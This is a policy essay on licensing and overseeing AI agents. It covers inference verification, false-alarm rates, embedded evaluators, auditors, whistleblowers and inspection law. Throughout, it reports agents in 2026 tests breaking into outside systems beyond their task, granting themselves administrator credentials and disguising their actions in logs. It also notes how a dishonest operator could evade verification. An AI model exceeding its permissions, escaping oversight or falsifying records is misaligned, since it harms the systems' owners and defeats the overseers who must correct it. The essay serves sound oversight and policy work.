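*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of Alice, who lets her agent trade up to $50,000 between a set start and end time. The permission ends at the end time without anyone having to find the agent. Similarly, the European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act could let consumers require a shopping agent to ask them before making purchases that meet criteria they choose, such as a maximum price.

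A licensing law could require the signed message to include the operator's licence number. Checking the number takes no more skill than checking a chip's signature, so it would work even against a very capable developer. Spending limits are harder to enforce. A website that receives a $10,000 order can't check whether the agent has already spent $45,000 elsewhere unless websites share their records.

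Identifiers can also fail if someone steals them. Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government, objects that registering agents achieves nothing unless the agents can also prove their identity as securely as people can with Estonian ID cards. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says it is too early to assess whether such schemes will work at scale.

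An unlicensed agent also has no reason to identify itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used login details that real users had accidentally exposed online. A website that doesn't check whether a person or an agent is logging in would not detect a missing licence.

### Refusing service

Websites could refuse agents without a valid licence. This is easiest for services that deal only with agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that a service also used by other software would find this harder, because ordinary programs don't have identifiers and giving them all one could be infeasible. A cloud company could ask for a licence before hosting a large model, but it might not recognise a small program that runs an agent by calling a model hosted elsewhere.

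Companies also have commercial reasons to keep agents off their websites. PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026) reports that Amazon changed its code to exclude competing agents, and that some companies fear losing advertising revenue if fewer people visit their sites. If a licensing law let each website owner decide which agents were safe, large platforms could use that power against rivals.

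Recent US developments favour giving agents access to platforms. Around August 2026, an appeals court lifted a preliminary order that Amazon had won against a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that, on the evidence before it, the court treated the user directing the agent as the person accessing Amazon's systems under a federal computer-crime law. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would go further, according to Biometric Update's *US Senator's draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents*. It would require platforms with more than 50 million US customers to keep an interface open to agents that users had authorised, and would bar them from unreasonably blocking those agents.

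Warner's draft is a consumer-protection measure, but a licensing law could use the same interface. If platforms had to admit all licensed agents and refuse all others, they would have less freedom to exclude competitors. The monitor would then need to keep an accurate public list of valid licences.

### Withdrawing permission

Cancelling an agent's licence works only once websites learn of it. Websites could check a central list before allowing each action, but if the list went down, honest agents everywhere might be stopped. If licences instead expire quickly, as chip operating licences would, the monitor can stop an agent by refusing to renew its licence.

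The attack on Hugging Face suggests how short these permissions would have to be. The writer Dubach counts 17,613 recorded actions, roughly 4,000 a day, between 9 July and 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off access. At that rate, agents with day-long permissions could take thousands of actions after the monitor decided to stop them. Hour-long permissions would limit them to fewer than 200.

The system that issues permissions also has to be out of the agents' reach. An agent that can issue its own permission has in effect escaped the licence, even if legitimate permissions expire quickly. OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials on 5 July after finding that the agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. Two weeks later, agents using a different model created a new administrator credential for themselves.

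### Is the declared model running?

A company could obtain a licence for one model and then run an altered or less restricted one. Chip attestation could reveal this. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also proposes sealed devices that could prevent a model from running without its required safeguards. These devices don't exist yet, so a monitor may have to examine the model's answers instead.

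In inference verification, the monitor runs its own trusted copy of the declared model on the same input and compares the results. But the results often differ even when the developer ran the declared model, for the same numerical reasons as in training. In one experiment cited in *DiFR*, researchers gave a model the same input 1,000 times with random choice switched off and got 80 different answers.

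*DiFR* deals with this by controlling the randomness that models normally use when they write. A model gives every possible next token a score, and many systems then add a random number to each score and choose the token with the highest total. If the operator and the monitor start their random-number generators from the same number, called a seed, they add the same random numbers. The monitor then calculates

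gap = highest total − total for the token the operator reported.

If the monitor's first choice is the same as the reported token, the gap is zero. If the monitor's first choice has a total of 8.3 and the reported token has 8.2, the gap of 0.1 could be a rounding difference. A gap of 4 would be suspicious, especially if similar gaps kept appearing. The monitor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares that average with the averages from honest runs.

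More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. The method needed at most 300 tokens of output to recognise almost perfectly when the researchers had compressed a model's parameters to four bits each, a common way to save money. A second version, which also compares short summaries of the model's internal calculations, needed two tokens. But these summaries show that the declared model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. A dishonest operator could write the text with another model and then feed it through the declared one.

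Checking an answer takes much less computing than generating it, because the monitor can process the finished text all at once. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) puts the speedup at three to ten times. A monitor that checked 1% of a company's output would therefore need about 0.1% to 0.3% of the computing used to produce all of it.

*DiFR* tested models with at most 30 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models have. When the operator and the monitor used different chips, the standard test sometimes missed the smallest changes, such as a slight increase in randomness. A skilled operator might be able to hide a small alteration within the differences the monitor has to tolerate.

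Newer systems try to remove the differences in output between runs of the same model. *EigenAI* (2026) fixes the hardware and software so that the same model, input and seed always produce the same output, which lets a monitor check for an exact match. *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens at normal speed, then checks them and goes back to redo any that don't match. Cryptographic proofs would let a monitor check an output without rerunning the model, but they are still far too slow. One method cited in *DiFR* took about 44 minutes per token for a model with seven billion parameters, so proving a 300-token answer would take about nine days.

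For a commercial model, the monitor also needs the developer's secret parameters, or a cluster that both sides trust. Even then, a perfect match shows only that the declared model produced the answer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running the models OpenAI had meant to test, so they would have passed inference verification.

### The burden of false alarms

Somebody has to watch an agent's actions to find out what it is doing. There are far too many actions for people to read, so the first check would probably be another AI system that flags suspicious ones.

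Suppose licensed agents take a million actions a day, ten of which breach a licence condition. A monitoring system that catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 0.1% of permitted actions would raise 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. The table shows the effect of lower false-alarm rates, assuming a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm.

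| Permitted actions wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Hours of checking a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% | 168 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8% | 18 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 47% | 3 |

Reviewing the alarms in the first row would keep 21 people busy for eight hours a day. A second automatic check could reduce that work. If it kept 90% of the true alarms and dismissed 99% of the false ones, about 8 true and 10 false alarms would remain. But it would have to make different mistakes from the first system, which is unlikely if both use the same AI model.

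Ten minutes may also be optimistic. METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI for a total of six days to investigate the July attack. They used about $400,000 in AI credits, partly for experiments, and examined about 1,300 records of agents' work. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable.

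The records may also be false. METR found that agents successfully disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the records it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitoring systems use. The two findings may concern different records. Either way, a licence should require logs that agents can't alter.

Real breaches may be rarer than in the example. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. If each incident involved one run, about one run in 47,000 contained a breach. A detection system that flagged 0.1% of innocent runs would have raised about 141 false alarms. A company could investigate that many once, but might struggle to do so every day.

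Longer attacks give a monitor more chances to detect them. If each harmful action had an independent 1% chance of being recognised, 300 such actions would give a 95% chance of at least one alarm. But somebody then has to take the alarm seriously, which was the weakest part of OpenAI's response in July.

### Who noticed the 2026 breaches?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all said in 2026 that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The table covers three cases from OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the agents in these cases was running as a public product at the time.

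| Target | When the breach began | What the target noticed | When the developer recognised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Detected the attack and cut access by 13 July | 20 July |
| Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models | From April | Two of the three noticed nothing | After 21 July |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June, US time | Nothing until OpenAI wrote in September | By 12 August |

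The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught the attack but did not know who was responsible. Hugging Face's records contained the name of an OpenAI server, but the companies connected the attack to OpenAI only when they compared their findings on 20 July. With a public register of operators and their servers, including emergency contacts, Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI sooner, even though the agents carried no identifiers.

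OpenAI could have acted much earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent communicating in an unauthorised way, and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. A security alarm on 27 June led staff to discover the same kind of activity, but they decided the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal system. It made some repairs and resumed cyber tests on 7 July.

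A licence that required companies to report such a loss of control within 24 hours would have given the monitor a warning by 6 July, five days before the agents entered Hugging Face's main systems. The monitor might still have misjudged it, as OpenAI's own staff did. A stronger condition would keep the tests switched off until someone outside the team had approved the repairs. The company would have to explain why restarting was safe, so the monitor wouldn't need to understand the agents better than OpenAI did.

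OpenAI says its new monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate already knowing what to look for. Under its new procedure, safety, security and research staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm about it is false. A licence could make this procedure compulsory. But if 1,000 false alarms a day counted as serious, the company would either pause work constantly or start ignoring the rule.

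A licence could require developers to review their test records every week. The monitor could enforce this by checking that the reviews took place and examining a random sample of records itself. Anthropic reviewed its tests only after OpenAI disclosed its breach on 21 July, and published the results nine days later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest intrusions dated from April, and two of the three organisations had not noticed them, according to The State of AI. The evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three months, so weekly reviews would probably have found the intrusions much sooner.

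In the Medicare case, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got round the portal's restrictions and obtained public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. During a review of billions of agent runs, OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the responsible Australian agency.

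A duty to tell victims within 72 hours of discovering a breach would have brought the notice forward to about 15 August, but would not have led to the breach being discovered any earlier. The notice also needs to reach the right person. OpenAI wrote to a public mailbox that the agency checked once a day, so staff didn't see the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI's policy on reporting misbehaviour by its models puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Delaying publication may protect victims while they repair their systems, but that doesn't justify delaying a private warning.

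These cases are a biased sample, because they include only breaches that somebody found and disclosed. They suggest that requiring companies to examine their own records and report quickly would catch many breaches without a monitor more capable than the companies. But the companies in these cases eventually searched their records and published what they found. If a company wanted to hide a breach, the monitor would need its own access to the logs and a way to tell whether they were complete.

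### Agents on openly available models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. If an authority later withdraws the model's licence, the copies keep working. An operator can also train the model further or remove the instructions that restrain it. The safeguards that made OpenAI's models much less likely to attack other systems would then depend on the operator choosing to keep them.

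A strict licence would obstruct some legitimate uses of open models. When Hugging Face looked into the July attack, safeguards on commercial models hindered the investigation because they couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware. This also kept the stolen passwords in the logs from leaving the company's systems, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

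A monitor could still supervise companies that offer open models to the public. Inference verification is easier for open models because the monitor can download its own copy without the developer's cooperation. *DiFR* tried this kind of verification in a small study of companies that host Meta's Llama 3.1. It also cites an evaluation of companies hosting the open model Kimi K2, in which some hosts' tool use was only 61% to 72% similar to that of the reference version. A monitor would therefore need to distinguish careless hosting from deliberate changes.

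Private operators are much harder to reach. At $2 per chip-hour, an eight-chip server costs $16 an hour to rent, so a criminal group could afford several. Requiring a licence from everyone who rents that much compute would affect universities and small firms, and wouldn't cover people who own their servers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges that its approach could govern only the most advanced AI, so it would leave out older and smaller chips that can run a modest agent.

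The monitor's best opportunity to enforce a licence is before a developer publishes the model. When deciding whether to allow publication, the monitor must consider what others could do with the model after removing its safeguards, which is harder to judge than how it behaves as published. If the monitor wrongly allows publication, websites can still refuse to let unlicensed agents make payments or sign contracts. That would do little against an agent that, like those in July, breaks into a system without the owner's permission.

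## Who could monitor when the state has no technical lead?

A government institute is the obvious monitor for a licensing regime, because it has no product to sell and the law can let it demand records. But it has far less money and fewer specialists than the companies it would watch. Private auditors, outside evaluators working inside the companies, cloud providers, employees and rival developers could supply some of what it lacks.

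| Candidate | Access | Skill | Independence | Motive to report a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Whatever the law grants | Good, but spread thinly | High from companies, lower from politicians | Strong, unless the breach embarrasses the government |
| Registered private auditor | Usually set by contract | Varies | Weak if the developer chooses and pays | Weak if a bad report loses the customer |
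| Embedded evaluator | Potentially close to an employee's | High | Depends on needing another invitation | Strong, but the developer may limit publication |
| Cloud provider | Chips, payments and power use, rarely the code | High for computing, lower for judging models | Weak if it owns part of the developer | Weak without a legal duty |
| Employee | Deep, but only into their own work | Equal to the developer's | Low while employed | Conscience against job and shares |
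| Rival developer | Very little without a legal order | Equal to the developer's | None | Strong, sometimes too strong |

No candidate is good in every column, so a regime would have to combine several candidates. Of the columns, access is the easiest for a legislature to change.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, with "employee-like access". An embedded evaluator can follow a model through training and question the people who built it, while an outside tester usually gets only the finished model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

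Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. By 15 October, six METR staff had company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). No other organisation has this level of access. SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

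The programme in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, is narrower. It involves four research groups.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them | Six staff for four months, with OpenAI choosing whom they may question |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One run only, with the scope of a second assessment not yet agreed |
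| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks from early December, and no publishing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Examine the inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the group's access is not comparable to an employee's. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages, as the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

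The terms, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, do protect the assessors in some ways. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work. But Apollo can publish something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A licensing monitor would also need to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and thezvi points out that none of the four assessments does this.

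Outside evaluators now have much better terms than in 2023, when METR's staff tested GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, the staff had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what they found. Transluce will now give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A licensing law could require evaluators to send the same unredacted report to the regulator.

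A few outsiders with good access can find weaknesses that a much larger company has missed. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and had found several new weaknesses. A regulator can't infer from their success how many weaknesses remain.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which examiners work full-time inside the largest banks. Those examiners have legal powers, but even these may not be enough. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified serious problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. An embedded evaluator without legal powers can only publish findings and rely on others to act on them.

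### Who pays the auditor

An audit requirement like the one in Illinois' SB 315 would ordinarily leave the developer to hire and pay the auditor. Registering auditors, as California's AB 1405 proposes, makes it easier to exclude bad ones but doesn't by itself change who pays. Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and regularly review each large developer. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) mentions no source of funding for them. The evaluators would have to tell the department within 72 hours about an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists. A developer's breach of its own safety plan might not qualify, so an evaluator who found one might have no duty to report it urgently.

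The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In a two-year experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some plants and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and their plants later polluted less.

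An AI regulator could copy most of this by charging every licensed developer a fee and assigning the auditors itself. The repeat measurements would be harder to copy, because two honest teams may disagree about whether a model is safe, while a second team can simply measure a chimney's smoke again. Random assignment would also work badly while only a handful of organisations can do the audits.

Current evaluators are funded in different ways. METR has raised commitments of about $71 million and takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access and AI credits, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Transluce is unpaid too, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going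 rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Refusing payment from developers removes only part of the pressure on a nonprofit. If its reputation depends on seeing the newest models, it still has to stay on good terms with the companies that provide them. A statutory right of access would help more than a larger grant, because developers could no longer punish a harsh report by withholding their next model.

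Future employment creates a subtler conflict of interest. *Trust but Verify*, a study of California's AI law by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), has two contributors who have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, and one who moved to the California agency that receives reports of AI incidents. Nothing suggests that any of them changed a conclusion to get a job. But the field is small and the companies pay several times what a regulator can, so many auditors will expect to work for a developer one day. Under US law, senior bank examiners must wait a year after leaving before they can work for a bank they supervised, and OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include a cooling-off period. A long ban would protect independence better, but it would discourage specialists from becoming auditors.

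### Boeing's employees as inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration must certify every new type of airliner, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. About 1,500 Boeing employees had authority to act for the agency while Boeing paid their salaries and managed their careers. They had the access and skill that an AI regulator would want.

In October 2018 and March 2019, two of Boeing's new 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The House transportation committee's final report (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. The aircraft was certified on the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds.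 At least four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the session, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency.

The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees. Of those who answered, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. The Transportation Department's inspector general (2021) found that key FAA certification engineers didn't know about the change, though some of the agency's flight-test staff did. A separate review by aviation authorities from several countries concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. By delegating the work, the agency had lost much of the knowledge it needed to supervise it.

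More expertise would not have solved every problem. The House committee also documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf and made it illegal for manufacturers to interfere with those employees' work.

Delegation had coexisted with a very good safety record for decades, and an AI regulator could hardly avoid it altogether. The regulator could let a developer's staff run tests and prepare evidence, but the Boeing case is a strong argument against letting them decide which changes are important enough to report to it. An AI developer changes its models far more often than Boeing changes an aircraft, so its staff would make that decision almost every day.

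### Cloud companies

A developer that rents chips leaves records with somebody else. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, would use these records in much the way that governments use banks to detect money laundering:

1. Before renting out a very large amount of compute, the provider establishes who the customer is and who owns it.
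2. The provider keeps records of how much each customer uses.
3. If the use crosses a threshold or looks suspicious, the provider reports it to the government.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes further roles for providers, including protecting models against theft and cutting off customers who break the rules. Most of this work requires no expertise in AI. Providers already count chip-hours for billing, and a regulator could add up reports from every provider to find a customer that had split a training run among ten providers.

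The true customer may be hard to find, because a developer can rent computing power through companies that seem unconnected with it. Working out what the customer is doing requires workload classification, which a skilled developer might deceive. Reports can also overwhelm the authority that receives them. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 financial year, partly because a bank risks a penalty for missing a report and faces almost no consequence for filing an unnecessary one. AI providers would file far fewer, but a clear threshold in chip-hours would still produce more useful reports than a duty to report anything odd.

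The conflict of interest is more serious. A provider that refused to host a run of 10^26 operations would lose about $140 million in rent. If it owned part of the developer, it could lose far more. In October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI had agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A report that reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth would have cut the value of Microsoft's stake by about $13.5 billion. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and rent chips to it. Google also trains its own models in its data centres, so it would be reporting on itself.

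The law should require these providers to report facts that a regulator can check against other evidence, such as chip deliveries or electricity bills, and should punish false figures. It should give much less weight to the providers' judgment about whether a customer's work is suspicious.

### Employees who report breaches

Employees can know things that an outsider would not think to ask about. A secret is also harder to keep when more people know it, because any of them may report it.

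The law can change how likely each person who knows is to report. In the example of the secret data centre, each person has a 1% yearly chance of reporting, so the chance of at least one report is 87% when 200 people know and 18% when 20 know. If fear halves each person's chance, those figures fall to 63% and 10%. If good protection doubles it instead, they rise to 98% and 33%. Protection therefore makes the most difference when the group is small, as it will be if AI agents take over much of the work.

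The real chances are unknown, and people in the same team are not independent, because they hear the same reassurances from the same managers. Volkswagen's software stayed secret for more than six years although the engineers who wrote it knew about it, and the Boeing employees who had heard about the simulator session worked for the FAA in that role.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. An accountant who noticed payments for undeclared chips might have to rely on more general employment law. The statute doesn't list private evaluators among the people to whom employees can safely report.

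An embedded evaluator learns much less in a company where employees think they could lose their jobs for talking to outsiders. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties.

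A licensing law could treat an accredited evaluator like a government official for this purpose. It could also pay whistleblowers for good information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. An AI researcher who reports a developer may lose shares worth millions, so protection against dismissal alone may not be enough. But rewards also attract false or trivial reports, which the monitor's staff have to read.

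### Rival developers

Rival developers have the specialists and AI systems that a government lacks. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of each other's public models. Both had relaxed some safeguards for the tests. Anthropic found concerning behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially over misuse, while OpenAI found that Claude models did less well against some attempts to get round their training. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that neither tested the other's newest model.

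The exercise shows that rivals can find faults in each other's models. But it was voluntary and covered models that customers could already use, so it gives little evidence of how a company would behave when testing a rival's unreleased model. The company might exaggerate the danger to delay a competitor, or copy what it learned. Two companies that expect to test each other every year might also tacitly agree to be lenient.

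A regulator can get help from a developer's rivals without trusting them. It could invite them to submit tests that every licensed model must take, and run those tests itself. It could also open an investigation based on a rival's accusation if the rival supplied evidence that someone else could check. Competition law would have to permit this contact, and the rival should never receive the other company's records.

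### Using the developer's own AI

A monitor with 100 staff could rent the same AI systems that its licence holders use and have thousands of agents examine the licence holders' records. METR and Redwood Research relied on such agents when they investigated the Hugging Face attack.

Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood investigator, wrote that what the analysis agents produced was often missing key details, wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the attack. In one case, an agent had used stolen login details to submit a malicious change to private software under an innocent description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second analysis agent, asked to review the case, thought the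 first might have overstated the problem. METR saw no straightforward lies and had no specific evidence that either analysis agent had deliberately played anything down, but a monitor that relied on their summaries would still have been misled.

Before trusting such a system, a monitor would need to confirm that it is running the model it thinks it is, which inference verification can help with. It would also need to run the model on computers that the developer can't see, since the monitor's questions would otherwise reveal its suspicions to the developer. Above all, it would need to measure how often the model misses a breach.

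A monitor can estimate how often a model misses breaches by hiding known breaches among real records. If the model finds all 60 of them, the monitor can be 95% confident that the model misses no more than about 5% of breaches of that kind. But real breaches may be of another kind, and a model that detects the test may perform better on the planted breaches than on real ones.

A second model from a rival company is a useful check. If each model misses 20% of breaches and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4%. But developers train their models on similar data by similar methods, so their mistakes may overlap. If the same disguises hide 15% of breaches from both models, the pair will miss at least 15%.

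The monitor can rely less on the model's judgment by requiring an agent that reports a breach to identify the log lines that show it, so that a person can confirm them in minutes. But when the agent reports that it has found nothing, a person can't check the answer without repeating the search. The developer also has a head start with each new model, and its agents have information about which records matter. AI tools can help a monitor review far more material, but they are unlikely to make it the developer's equal.

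### Building up the state

Governments can still do more with the powers they have. According to *Trust but Verify*, California's SB 53 leaves companies to design their own safety practices because they hold much of the expertise, and relies on government bodies to verify the companies' claims. The study concludes that the state needs a stronger system of evaluators for this to work.

Fees on developers could pay for some of the monitoring. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is funded by fees on those banks and can set its own pay scales. A fee fixed by statute would give developers less influence than one negotiated each year. Temporary posts for academics and company engineers would bring in expertise quickly, but they would create the same conflicts of interest over future employment that auditors have.

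Software could take over the most routine checks. A licence could require the developer to send signed, machine-readable records every day, and a simple program could compare the operations used with those permitted, confirm that each required test took place before release, and look for late incident reports. The program would need very little intelligence, so even a clever developer would find it hard to manipulate through argument. It would also leave the monitor's few specialists free for questions that need judgment. The developer could still send false records, so inspectors would have to compare a random sample with the originals.

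These programs and the people who run them also need protection. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. A regulator that held daily records from every leading developer would be a much more attractive target.

### The right to look

In the United States, the Supreme Court held in 1978 (*Marshall v. Barlow's*) that the Constitution generally requires workplace-safety inspectors to get a warrant if the owner refuses entry. They can get one by showing that they chose the site under a neutral plan, even if they don't suspect a particular breach. A random draw should qualify as such a plan. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the company, so the inspection can still be a surprise.

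Inspectors can enter without a warrant in a few industries with a long history of close regulation. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court counted only four: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running car junkyards. Congress could write a right of immediate entry into an AI licence, but a court might not accept AI as a fifth such industry, so a cautious monitor would get warrants in advance.

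Developers can seldom use trade secrecy to withhold information from an authority with a legal right to it, though it can be a reason to protect the information once the monitor has it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court considered secret data that a chemical company had submitted to register pesticides. It held that the company could claim compensation for disclosure only where the government had promised to keep the data secret. A licensing law should therefore specify, before anyone applies, who will see a developer's secrets, including any private auditors. Federal officials who leak trade secrets already commit a crime, and another federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation.

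The EU AI Act allows the European Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and to appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Neither American nor European inspectors can search a data centre in another country without that country's consent. The US and the EU could make inspection a condition of selling in their markets, but that condition would not apply to a company that kept its model for its own use.

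Legal privilege may be a bigger obstacle than trade secrecy. If a company's lawyers commission an investigation into an incident, the company can often keep their advice from a regulator, and Anthropic withholds privileged material even from METR. A licence could require the developer to keep its test results, training logs and incident records as ordinary business documents, because privilege doesn't cover facts just because a lawyer has received them.

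The most useful documents for a monitor may be those in which a company's own experts disagree with it. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by AI models, METR received an unredacted draft critique by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team. A monitor with a legal right to such critiques would get the judgment of people who know the systems as well as anyone. Companies might respond by writing fewer critiques, so the licence would have to require companies to write them as well as let the monitor read them.

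## What can a regulator do once it finds a breach?

A regulator that finds a breach has to stop it, then defend its decision if the company objects. Even a government with few AI specialists has the legal power to stop a company. The developer's skill matters much more when the regulator has to defend the decision with evidence that a judge will accept.

No AI licensing law has yet fixed the steps from a warning to prison, but other kinds of regulation suggest what each would need.

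| Response | What the monitor would have to prove | Likely procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Order to correct | The company has not met a condition, such as a required test | Written notice and a deadline |
| Fine | The company more likely than not broke a rule | A chance to reply, then a court |
| Loss of computing access | Records or measurements point to unlicensed work | Order to the company or its cloud provider, with quick review |
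| Suspension of a model | Good reason to suspect a serious danger | Immediate order, with a hearing within days |
| Withdrawal of the licence | A serious or repeated breach | Full hearing and appeal |
| Criminal charge | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt, usually with intent or recklessness | Trial |

By default, a US federal agency must give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before it starts to withdraw the licence, unless the breach was wilful or public safety requires faster action. Fines may take longer, because the US Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that people accused of securities fraud can insist on a jury before paying a civil penalty. If courts extended that ruling to AI licences, jurors would have to weigh the technical evidence.

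A regulator that cuts off some of a company's computing power has difficulty controlling which work stops. If the monitor declined to renew half of a company's chip operating licences, the company could drop some customers and keep the forbidden training run going. The regulator's order should therefore name the jobs that have to stop or the buildings that have to shut down. Inspectors could then confirm from the power meters that a building's chips were off.

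### Proving a technical breach

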